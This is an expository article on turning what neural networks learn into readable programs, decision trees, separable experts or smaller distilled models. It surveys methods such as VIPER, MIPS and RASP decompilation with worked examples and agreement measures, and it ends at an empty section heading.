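# Rewriting what a neural network has learned as a program, a set of experts or a smaller dense model

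## What it means to give a learned capability another form

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters or weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Large networks have billions of parameters. A learned capability is a kind of task that a trained network can do, as shown by its behaviour on a stated range of inputs. Examples include sorting short lists of whole numbers and writing working computer code.

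Researchers have found several ways to convert a capability that a neural network has learned into another form. The new form may be a program that people can read, a set of modules that an engineer can keep or delete separately, or a smaller network that imitates the larger one. The original model is the network being converted, and the replacement is whatever takes over its work.

### Sorting a list in four forms

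A network with enough training in sorting lists returns 4, 9, 10, 15 when given 10, 15, 4, 9. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every input, thousands of parameters contribute to each output, and no single one contains the sorting rule. A reader could learn almost nothing about the rule from their values.

A program can produce the same outputs:

```
last = minus infinity
while some number in the list is greater than last:
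    last = the smallest number in the list greater than last
    output last
```

A reader can work out that this succeeds on every finite list without duplicates, because each output is larger than the last and the rule never skips a number. Testing alone could not establish this, no matter how many lists we tried.

Some neural networks contain many small networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of input. In ordinary networks of this type, a single task still uses most or all of the experts across its whole input. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) attributes this partly to the experts often specialising in low-level patterns such as prepositions or punctuation. If a network instead used the same few experts whenever it sorted a list, an engineer could keep those and delete the others.

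A smaller network, the student, can also learn the capability by training on the larger network's outputs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports that one transformer layer is enough in principle to sort, so a deeper sorting network has more capacity than the task needs, which leaves room for a smaller student.

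### Reasons to convert

One reason to give a capability another form is to reduce cost. Many applications need only one capability, such as code generation or mathematical reasoning, but as Wang and colleagues point out, their operators still have to pay for the computation and memory to run the full model.

People can also read a short program line by line, and can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. This kind of proof, called formal verification, is generally far more practical for a small, explicit program than for a network with billions of weights.

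Separable modules would also let developers control individual capabilities. A developer could replace the module that handles medical text, or ship a version without the one that holds dangerous knowledge. In an undivided network, nobody can isolate or update a capability without retraining and redeploying the whole system.

A conversion that serves one of these aims may not help with the others. For example, a student model a tenth the size of its teacher takes less compute to run but is just as hard to interpret.

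### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the design behind current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or, in the sorting task, a number. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks. In each block, attention moves information between positions, and then the MLP layer, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. After the last block, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model outputs one token, often the most probable, appends it to the input and runs again.

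Attention works by matching. From the vector at position $i$ the model computes a query $q_i$, and from each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Position $i$ then receives a weighted average of the values, with weights

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{s \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_s)}$$

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered a short program from a small sorting transformer. The program shows that the transformer's attention weights are largest for numbers slightly above the current one and smaller for numbers further up. Once the model has output 4, attention at that position collects mostly 9, with some 10 and 15, and the MLP layer turns this mixture into the single answer 9. At 15 there is no larger number, so attention spreads over many positions,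 and the MLP layer converts that pattern into the mark that ends the list. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, describe a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layer that also matches each number to the next larger one. The four-line program above works similarly, but it compares numbers exactly, whereas the network weighs them approximately.

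### A layer made of experts

A mixture of experts, or MoE, is a transformer in which many small networks take the place of the single MLP layer in a block. A learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token. With $x$ for the token's vector, $r(x)$ for the router's scores and $E_i$ for expert number $i$, the layer computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(r(x)), \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{Top-}k(p)} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

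For each token, only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run. Suppose a layer has four experts, $k$ is 2, and the router's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are then about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer's output is 0.64 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.24 times the output of expert 2. Some designs, including the one Wang and colleagues use, add shared experts that run on every token.

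An MoE therefore has both active parameters, which it uses on one token, and total parameters, which a computer must hold in memory. The model that Wang and colleagues trained runs 8 of 128 experts per token and has about 1 billion active parameters out of 14 billion. Running only some of the experts saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of them. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe the MoE as the dominant architecture among the most capable language models. They give its memory demand as the reason for turning one into a dense model that can run on a single graphics processor or a personal device.

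### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, a method usually credited to Hinton and others in 2015. The student can learn from the teacher's final answers alone, but the teacher's full probabilities carry more information, since they also show which other answers came close. Training then needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$. The common choice is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler):

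$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In the sorting example, suppose the list so far ends in 4 and three continuations are possible.

| Next number | Teacher | Student | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2355 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 |
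| 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 |

The terms add up to 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average of this sum over many positions. The teacher's probabilities weight the terms, so the penalty is large when the student gives a near-zero probability to a token that has a meaningful probability under the teacher. If the student had given 15 a probability of 0.001, that term alone would have been 0.46.

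### Three things a check can compare

Anyone who builds a replacement needs to know how close it is to the original. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such comparisons, groups measures by whether they compare task performance, outputs on individual inputs, or what happens inside the networks.

Task scores are easy to compare, but two models with the same score can still give different answers. Suppose each model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. They never disagree if they give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, but they disagree on twenty questions if they have no missed questions in common. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, disagreement can range from the difference between the two error rates to their sum (up to 100%).

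In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied language models that had been compressed, for instance by storing their weights at lower precision. The compressed models were often about as accurate as the originals, but some answers changed from right to wrong and a similar number changed from wrong to right.

Output agreement is the share of inputs on which the replacement gives the same output as the original model. It should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on at least 81% of inputs by chance, because both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 of them. For two models with that accuracy, 85% agreement would be weak evidence that the replacement had copied the original rather than only learned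 the same task.

KL divergence also compares outputs, but a small divergence does not guarantee the same choice. In the table above, teacher and student both rank 9 first. If a teacher instead assigns three options probabilities of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12, and its student assigns them 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12, the divergence is only 0.0009, about a ninetieth of the earlier figure, yet the top choice changes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this relation on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. For one model on one collection of text, the share of changed top choices grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold across models and texts. In about 11% of pairs of altered copies from different models and texts, the copy with the lower divergence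 had more changed choices. This happened in only 0.2% of pairs from the same model and text. The experiments did not include distilled students, so the exact rates may not carry over to them.

Closeness to the original also does not determine how well a replacement does the task. Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from the same model. The two resulting models diverged equally from the original and changed nearly the same share of its choices. On a set of school mathematics problems, one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

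**Internal computation.** Two networks can also give identical outputs on every test but compute them differently. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct numbers, changing only the random starting weights. All the models they compared sorted perfectly at that length. The researchers then used ablation, which means switching off or deleting part of a network to see what changes. When they removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while the others sorted almost no lists correctly, so only some of the models had depended on that layer.

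On random lists of 16, models that use one attention layer cannot be told apart from those that use both by their scores or outputs. On longer lists, the models that use both layers still sort almost perfectly, while the others fail. The likely cause is that numbers drawn from the same range lie closer together in value when the list is longer. Models that use one attention layer cannot sort even a short list of consecutive integers, but such lists are so rare in training that the failure never showed in the scores. Models that use more of the network are not always better, however. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, the models that relied on one attention layer did better on long inputs.

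Any figure for agreement between a network and its converted form therefore applies to a particular set of inputs. How closely the new form must match the network's internal computation depends on the purpose of the conversion. A program meant to explain a network that sorts lists has to follow the network's computation, including its mistakes on consecutive integers. For someone who only wants sorted lists, a program that uses a different method and avoids those mistakes is an improvement.

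### Agreement over a whole run

Most of these systems make many decisions in a row. A model that sorts 100 numbers produces 100 outputs, and a language model chooses a new token hundreds of times in one answer. Suppose a replacement agrees with the original on 99% of single decisions, and that disagreements strike independently. The chance of no disagreement is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

for a run of 100 steps, and about 85% for a run of 16. To reach a 95% chance of a clean run of 100 steps, the replacement would need to agree on about 99.95% of single decisions. Reported figures are comparable only if they count the same thing. The match accuracy that Huang and colleagues report for their programs is of the strict kind: a list counts as a match only if the program and the network give the same prediction at every output position.

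The 37% figure is based on the simplification that disagreements are independent. Felicio found that they cluster when one language model drafts text for another to check. With clustering, more runs have no disagreements than the figure implies, and the remaining runs tend to have several. Researchers also often measure agreement per decision by giving both models the same preceding text at every step. In use, each model continues from its own output, so after one different token the two have different inputs. Their outputs may then diverge further, or they may reach the same answer if the token was a harmless synonym.

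## A control policy rewritten as a decision tree

A control policy is a rule that picks an action for every state a system can be in. For a cart with a pole balanced on top, the state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and the action is a push to the left or right. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns such a policy by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, which is the total reward over a run.

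A decision tree can express the same kind of rule through a series of comparisons. Each internal node compares one number in the state with a fixed threshold and sends the state down one of two branches, and each leaf holds an action. The states that reach a leaf form a box in which the action is always the same. A solver can therefore treat the policy as a finite list of cases, which makes trees much easier to verify than networks.

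### How VIPER builds the tree

The obvious way to copy a network into a tree is to fit the tree to the network's recorded states and actions, but the tree's small errors lead it into states that the network never visited. A good network keeps the pole close to upright, so its recordings contain few steep angles, and a tree fitted to them has few examples of what to do once the pole starts to tip.

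Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that deals with this problem. It takes its basic loop from an earlier algorithm, DAgger:

1. Run the network and record each state it visits, together with the action it chooses.
2. Fit a decision tree to these pairs.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record the states it reaches.
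4. Compute the network's action for each of those states, add the new pairs to the data, and fit a new tree to everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that performs best in test runs.

DAgger in its plain form treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad. VIPER weights them by what they could cost. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network from then on, and let $V(s)$ be the return from following the network straight away. The weight of a state is

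$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the loss from taking the worst available action there. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a fresh training sample from the data, picking states with probability proportional to their weight.

Suppose the data contain only two states, with these made-up values:

| State | Times in the data | Return after left | Return after right | Network's action | Weight |
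|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole nearly upright | 1,000 | 100 | 98 | Left | 2 |
| Pole about to fall | 50 | 10 | 90 | Right | 80 |

Suppose also that the tree is too small to give different actions in the two situations. Always going left agrees with the network on 95% of the data, but its mistakes reduce expected return by 50 × 80 = 4,000. Always going right agrees on only 5%, but its mistakes reduce expected return by 1,000 × 2 = 2,000. With VIPER's weights, the falling pole makes up about two thirds of the training sample, so the fitted tree goes right and is the better controller, even though it agrees with the network far less often.

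Bastani and colleagues proved that the losses assigned to the tree's actions, added up over the tree's own runs, equal the difference in expected return between tree and network. If one wrong action can forfeit all later reward, the guarantee for plain DAgger allows a shortfall in return that grows with the square of the run's length. They proved that with the weights, the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length, provided the policy is accurate in the critical states. The theorem relies on a property that standard tree-fitting lacks, so it motivates VIPER but doesn't strictly apply to it. VIPER still did well in tests, reaching a perfect score on the Atari game Pong with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger.

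### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues proved a different property for each task:

| Task | Tree | Property | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes to the state leave the action unchanged | At five randomly chosen states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | After a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up | First ten steps, with linearised physics |
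| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 nodes | The system settles upright from nearby states | Tree copied from a different teacher |

The Atari result shows the least of these about how well the tree plays, because the researchers had no equations for the game and so could not prove that the tree wins. Checking the tree took under three seconds per state. For a comparable network, Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

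Simplified Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and its equations are known. The proof is by induction. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the game never ends. Both the physics and the tree are piecewise linear, so the solver Z3 can search for a lost ball by solving a set of linear inequalities. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test runs, but Z3 found a failure. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss. Either adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle by one unit fixed this, and Z3 proved each repaired version correct in under five seconds.

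The proof in the last row of the table is about a tree that was not copied from the network. The network and the tree copied from it both earned full reward on cart-pole, but neither was stable, because the reward only requires that the pole does not fall. The researchers therefore fitted another tree to a classical controller computed from the equations of motion. They also extracted a 9,757-node tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. It earned a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but they proved nothing about it.

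### Drones that exchange messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies the approach to a team of networks. In its main experiment, five simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. Each drone observes only its surroundings. At every step it also sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells. The drones learned how to use these messages during training.

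The researchers collected 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 runs and fitted a tree for each drone, without VIPER's weights or repeated rounds. On 20,000 other pairs, trees of depth 15, with about 1,800 internal nodes, agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. Trees of depth 20, with about 4,200 internal nodes, agreed 98.3% of the time, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. If disagreements are independent, a tree with 97.9% agreement has only about a 1.4% chance of matching its network through all 200 steps.

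Much of the agreement came from 50 features that the researchers designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range. Given only the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes, a tree of depth 15 reached 78.2% agreement. Someone who did not already know which quantities mattered would have made a much worse copy.

To verify the trees, Farooq and Iqbal translated them into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. They set thresholds for 18 properties, and the trees met 16. These are some of the results, next to what happened when they simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs:

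| Property | Requirement | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures every target in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% | Not given |

The two failures are in the last two rows. The trees passed all five safety properties, including limits on deadlock and on drones losing contact. The failure to capture every target is hard to interpret because it appears to contradict another result. The trees reportedly met another of the 18 properties, which requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70%, but there are only three targets and the paper evaluates both properties over the same 200 steps.

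PRISM's calculations are exact, but the model it checks is approximate. A full model of five drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones two at a time and added up the collision probabilities of the ten pairs. If the probability for each pair is right, the sum cannot understate the risk. But they calculated those probabilities by replacing the other three drones with statistics from another 1,000 runs, so they do not claim that their figures are guaranteed upper bounds.

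### Reading a tree with thousands of nodes

A tree of depth 15 makes at most 15 comparisons on any one input, which a person can follow. A person could hardly take in the whole policy, which has about 1,800 leaves for each drone. Farooq and Iqbal treat the full trees as objects for verification, and suggest that human auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. An auditor could learn from these why a drone moved as it did in a dangerous spot, but little about the rest of its behaviour.

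*Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) describes work from the 1980s in which chess experts struggled to understand a program whose explanations took the form of a complex decision tree. However, in an experiment with 231 people, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that participants predicted an agent's actions better from a tree than from a text description, although they rated the text as more useful.

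The trees are large partly because each node tests a single number, so a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) give the example of a grid where the best action depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. The tree needs 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid, while one test on a weighted sum of the two coordinates works for every size they tried.

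The fitting procedure also adds nodes that the task doesn't need. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) found that trees for cart-pole grew far larger than necessary when the size limit allowed it. They pruned one to six leaves without losing performance. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained trees directly on reward, without using a network. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal cart-pole control, and 64 for a harder version in which the cart must first swing the pole up.

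Pruning reduces performance more on harder tasks. For a simulated moon lander, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned 89.8% of the network's return with 1,024 leaves and 78.4% with 32. Return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank (it was 62.1% with 126 leaves), and it varied widely from run to run. Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and did not test the trees on readers.

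### From the tree back to the network

The main objection to this approach is that a proof about the tree does not carry over to the network, because the network may do things that the tree does not reproduce. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. In VIPER's simplified Pong, for example, Z3 found a fault in the tree that the network did not have, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had faults of its own.

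High agreement helps less than one might expect. If the tree and the network disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, and a run lasts $H$ steps, Farooq and Iqbal give this bound on the probability of a bad event:

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

For the drones, $H\varepsilon$ is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. To certify the 1% collision limit with this bound, the tree would have to disagree with the network on at most about one step in 29,000.

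Farooq and Iqbal rely on their simulations instead, where the safety figures for trees and networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. They plausibly attribute this to the fact that only 7% of the disagreements occur when another drone is within two cells. But we could learn just as much about the networks from these simulations without building the trees. The simulations also cover only drones that start at random positions, and clustered starts could be more dangerous.

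One way around the objection is to deploy the tree instead of the network, so that the proof applies to the system in use. However, the tree often performs worse. With trees of at most 1,024 leaves, Ringer and Tokic measured a return of 5,023 on half-cheetah, compared with 8,898 for the network, and 1,815 on a walking robot, compared with 3,917. On easier tasks the trees did about as well as the networks, and on one version of the moon lander the tree did better, scoring 233 to the network's 149.

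*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copied a moon-lander network into a tree and into a logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree agreed with the network on 78.0% of states but achieved 45.6% of the network's return, while the regression agreed on 73.0% and achieved 198.4%. The network played fairly poorly, so choosing different actions could increase the return.

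Imitation may be unnecessary if the tree is going to replace the network anyway, and *SPOT* (2025) argues for optimising the tree directly for return. Still, the network can be a useful guide. Zhu and colleagues failed to train a simple linear controller for a pendulum with a weak motor, despite many attempts at tuning. When they used a trained network as the model to imitate, they quickly found a controller that worked.

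### A verified program beside the network

Zhu and colleagues keep the network in charge and use a verified program as a shield. For a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the program can be a single line:

$$\text{push} = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

To prove the program safe, the method searches for a polynomial $E$ of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control. The program can then never leave the region where $E \le 0$. If no single line works for all starting states, the method divides them up and finds a line for each part.

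In use, the network proposes an action and a model of the physics predicts the next state. If that state is inside the safe region, the action goes ahead; otherwise the program's action replaces it. The system therefore stays in the region however badly the network behaves. The program doesn't have to copy the network closely. A poor copy would override the network more often, but the system would still be safe.

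Zhu and colleagues tested this on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In eight of the tasks, the unshielded networks sometimes broke the safety rule, and the shields prevented every violation. On the pendulum, the unshielded network failed 60 times, and the shield prevented these failures with 65 interventions. The shields added between 2% and 21% to the running time and kept most of the benefit of using a network. In a driving task, the shielded network took 146 steps on average to reach a steady state, while the program alone took 514.

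The worst case was an 18-variable oscillator, where the shield intervened 93,703 times, about a quarter of them unnecessarily. A more basic limitation is that the method needs equations for the system. It can allow for disturbances of a known maximum size, but the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and many systems have no model this precise.

### Exact conversion

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, construct a tree that gives the same action as the network on every input. Their method works for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once you know which units have positive inputs, the network is a linear function.

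Their smallest example has one hidden unit, with output $z = \max(x_1, 0)$, and scores three actions as 0.001, 0 and $z$. The network picks the action with the highest score. The conversion goes as follows:

1. Split on whether the hidden unit is on. If $x_1 \le 0$, then $z = 0$ and action 1 always wins, so this branch ends in a leaf.
2. If $x_1 > 0$, the scores are 0.001, 0 and $x_1$, and either action 1 or action 3 could win. Split again at $x_1 = 0.001$.
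3. Below or at that value the leaf gives action 1, and above it the leaf gives action 3.

Larger networks need the same two kinds of split, first on the hidden units and then on the scores. Before each split, the algorithm solves small linear programs to check which sides an input can reach, and skips any branch that none can. The result is a soft decision tree, whose nodes test weighted sums of all the inputs. Chang and colleagues proved that the tree's output equals the network's for every input, so any property proved for the tree also holds for the network.

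The drawback is that the tree can be large. The upper bound on its number of nodes grows as a power of the width of the hidden layers, with an exponent equal to the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With four inputs and two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 256. The networks in the experiments were small, with two or four inputs and at most a few dozen units per hidden layer, and each conversion took less than a minute.

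Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network on a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. But it was still slow. When the researchers checked the car's whole run at once, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds for runs longer than 64 steps, even with the three-leaf tree. With the equivalent network, it reached that limit after 38 steps.

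In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extended exact conversion to other network designs, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Image tasks can still be too large for the method. They concede that the trees may be too complex for people to understand, since every node combines many inputs. To explain a network's decisions, they use the tree to calculate how much each input contributed to the output.

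## Programs recovered from trained networks

A decision tree suits a controller that reads a few numbers and picks an action. A network that reads text or lists needs a replacement that can handle inputs of different lengths, so researchers convert such networks into programs with variables and steps. One way is to record what happens inside the network as it runs, then search for code that reproduces the recordings. The other is to translate the weights into code, then delete the parts that make little difference to the output.

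### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, took the first route with a method called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $y_i$ is the output, and $f$ and $g$ are small feed-forward networks. If only a limited number of hidden states ever occur, the network is a finite state machine, which means that a table listing the next state for each combination of state and input describes it completely. MIPS finds the states and then looks for short formulas that reproduce the table:

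1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights give the same behaviour, because a network can stretch or rotate its hidden state and undo the change when it computes the output. MIPS looks for a version with many zeros and whole numbers, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
3. Record the hidden states and work out which bits or integers they stand for.
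4. Search for the simplest formulas that turn the old state and the input into the new state and the output.

In step 3, suppose that a hidden state with one dimension takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, and each value equals 1.5 times a whole number plus 0.2. The state therefore stands for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. With its variables renamed, the program is:

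```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits c, d:
    output c XOR d XOR carry
    carry = 1 if c + d + carry > 1, otherwise 0
```

The recovered program uses XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program is a ripple-carry adder, a standard method in computer hardware, and the network learned it from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly. As with decision trees, the proof covers the program and not the network it came from.

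The simplification in step 2 makes the result much easier to read. For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced five interlocking equations full of constants such as 190 and 472. With it, MIPS produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, most of them simple operations on lists of bits or integers. Michaud and colleagues had discarded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the failures come from the extraction rather than the training. They also gave GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, examples from the same tasks and asked for a program. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison was of interest because MIPS used no code written by people, and was not meant to show that MIPS was the better programmer. Language models have improved greatly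 since.

Some of the failures occurred because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong integers in the table. No simple formula then fit the table exactly, even when a person could see the intended rule. Other networks did not behave as finite state machines. When the task was to find the most frequent number, the networks stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS could not express.

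### Python for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, fitted code to much larger networks, including a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They looked for a separate program for each attention head rather than one program for the whole model. An attention layer usually has several heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. For a given text, each head produces its own table of attention weights $a_{ij}$.

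The researchers recorded these tables while the model processed short, simple stories. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, a summary of the largest weights and asked for a Python function that predicts the whole table from the text. The function could use standard tools for analysing grammar. They scored the function, showed Claude where it had done best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version scored higher on new text. Producing 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150.

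The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. With $\hat a_{ij}$ for the program's weights, it is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives the first token all the weight. The IoU is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. Since the weights at each position add up to 1, a program that misplaces a fraction $t$ of the weight has an IoU of $(1-t)/(1+t)$. An IoU of 0.69 therefore means about 18% of the weight is misplaced.

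Hayes and colleagues report two different sets of averages for the best program they found for each head:

| Model | Heads | Best program (main text) | Best program (appendix) | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3B | 672 | 0.79 | Not given | Not given |

Heads in the fourth model, BERT, were harder to match. BERT reads text in both directions, while the others look only at earlier tokens.

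The last column is surprisingly low. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best match was a program written for another head. So the language model was not very good at explaining the particular head it was shown, but it produced a useful library of common patterns, and the search found which one suited each head.

Many of these patterns are very simple. Programs that put most of the weight on the first token closely match a large share of GPT-2's heads. Such heads are often attention sinks, which put their weight on the first token because the weights have to add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to collect. We can match a head like this closely with a program and still learn little about how the model works.

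### Replacing heads with their programs

To test whether the programs can stand in for the attention heads, Hayes and colleagues substituted them into the running model, starting with the best matches. Each program replaces only a head's table of attention weights. The network still computes the values that the head combines, and the MLP layers, which hold most of a typical transformer's parameters, remain unchanged.

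They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

A wrong program can disrupt the rest of the network, though, so the fairer comparison is with deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. The programs therefore carry useful information, but not for all the heads they match.

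The results on multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence. Hayes and colleagues replaced 30–40% of the heads with programs without a significant loss of accuracy on six question sets, and concluded that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads preserved accuracy nearly as well, for up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The test therefore mostly shows that the questions do not depend on those heads. It would also miss small losses, because each set had only 200 questions, giving a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

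### A language shaped like a transformer

The second route needs a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced one, RASP, in 2021. Its `select` operation compares every position with every other and marks which ones match, for example "the position just before this one" or "any position with the same token". `aggregate` then averages a quantity over the selected positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does.

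At first, researchers could only convert programs into networks. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. This gives interpretability researchers networks whose workings they already know, and several groups have practised recovering the programs from them. But a network built from a program is likely to be much tidier than one that has learned from data.

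In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers whose parts must read and write separate, discrete variables. This restriction lets researchers print the whole trained network as Python and step through it in an ordinary debugger. One of the networks checks whether two kinds of brackets are properly nested. Its first attention head copies the previous token to each position, which exposes illegal pairs such as "(}", and a head in the second layer passes this information to later positions. The method cannot convert a transformer already trained in the usual way.

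Huang and colleagues, whose sorting program appeared earlier, closed that gap for small models. Their version of the language, D-RASP, has four main operations:

| Operation | What it computes | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | A score for each pair of positions | Comparison of queries and keys |
| `aggregate` | An average weighted by the softmax of those scores | Collection of values |
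| `element_wise_op` | A function of the variables at one position | MLP layer |
| `project` | A score for each possible next token | Final scoring step |

Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token at each position and the position's number. Each is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

### Translating the weights exactly

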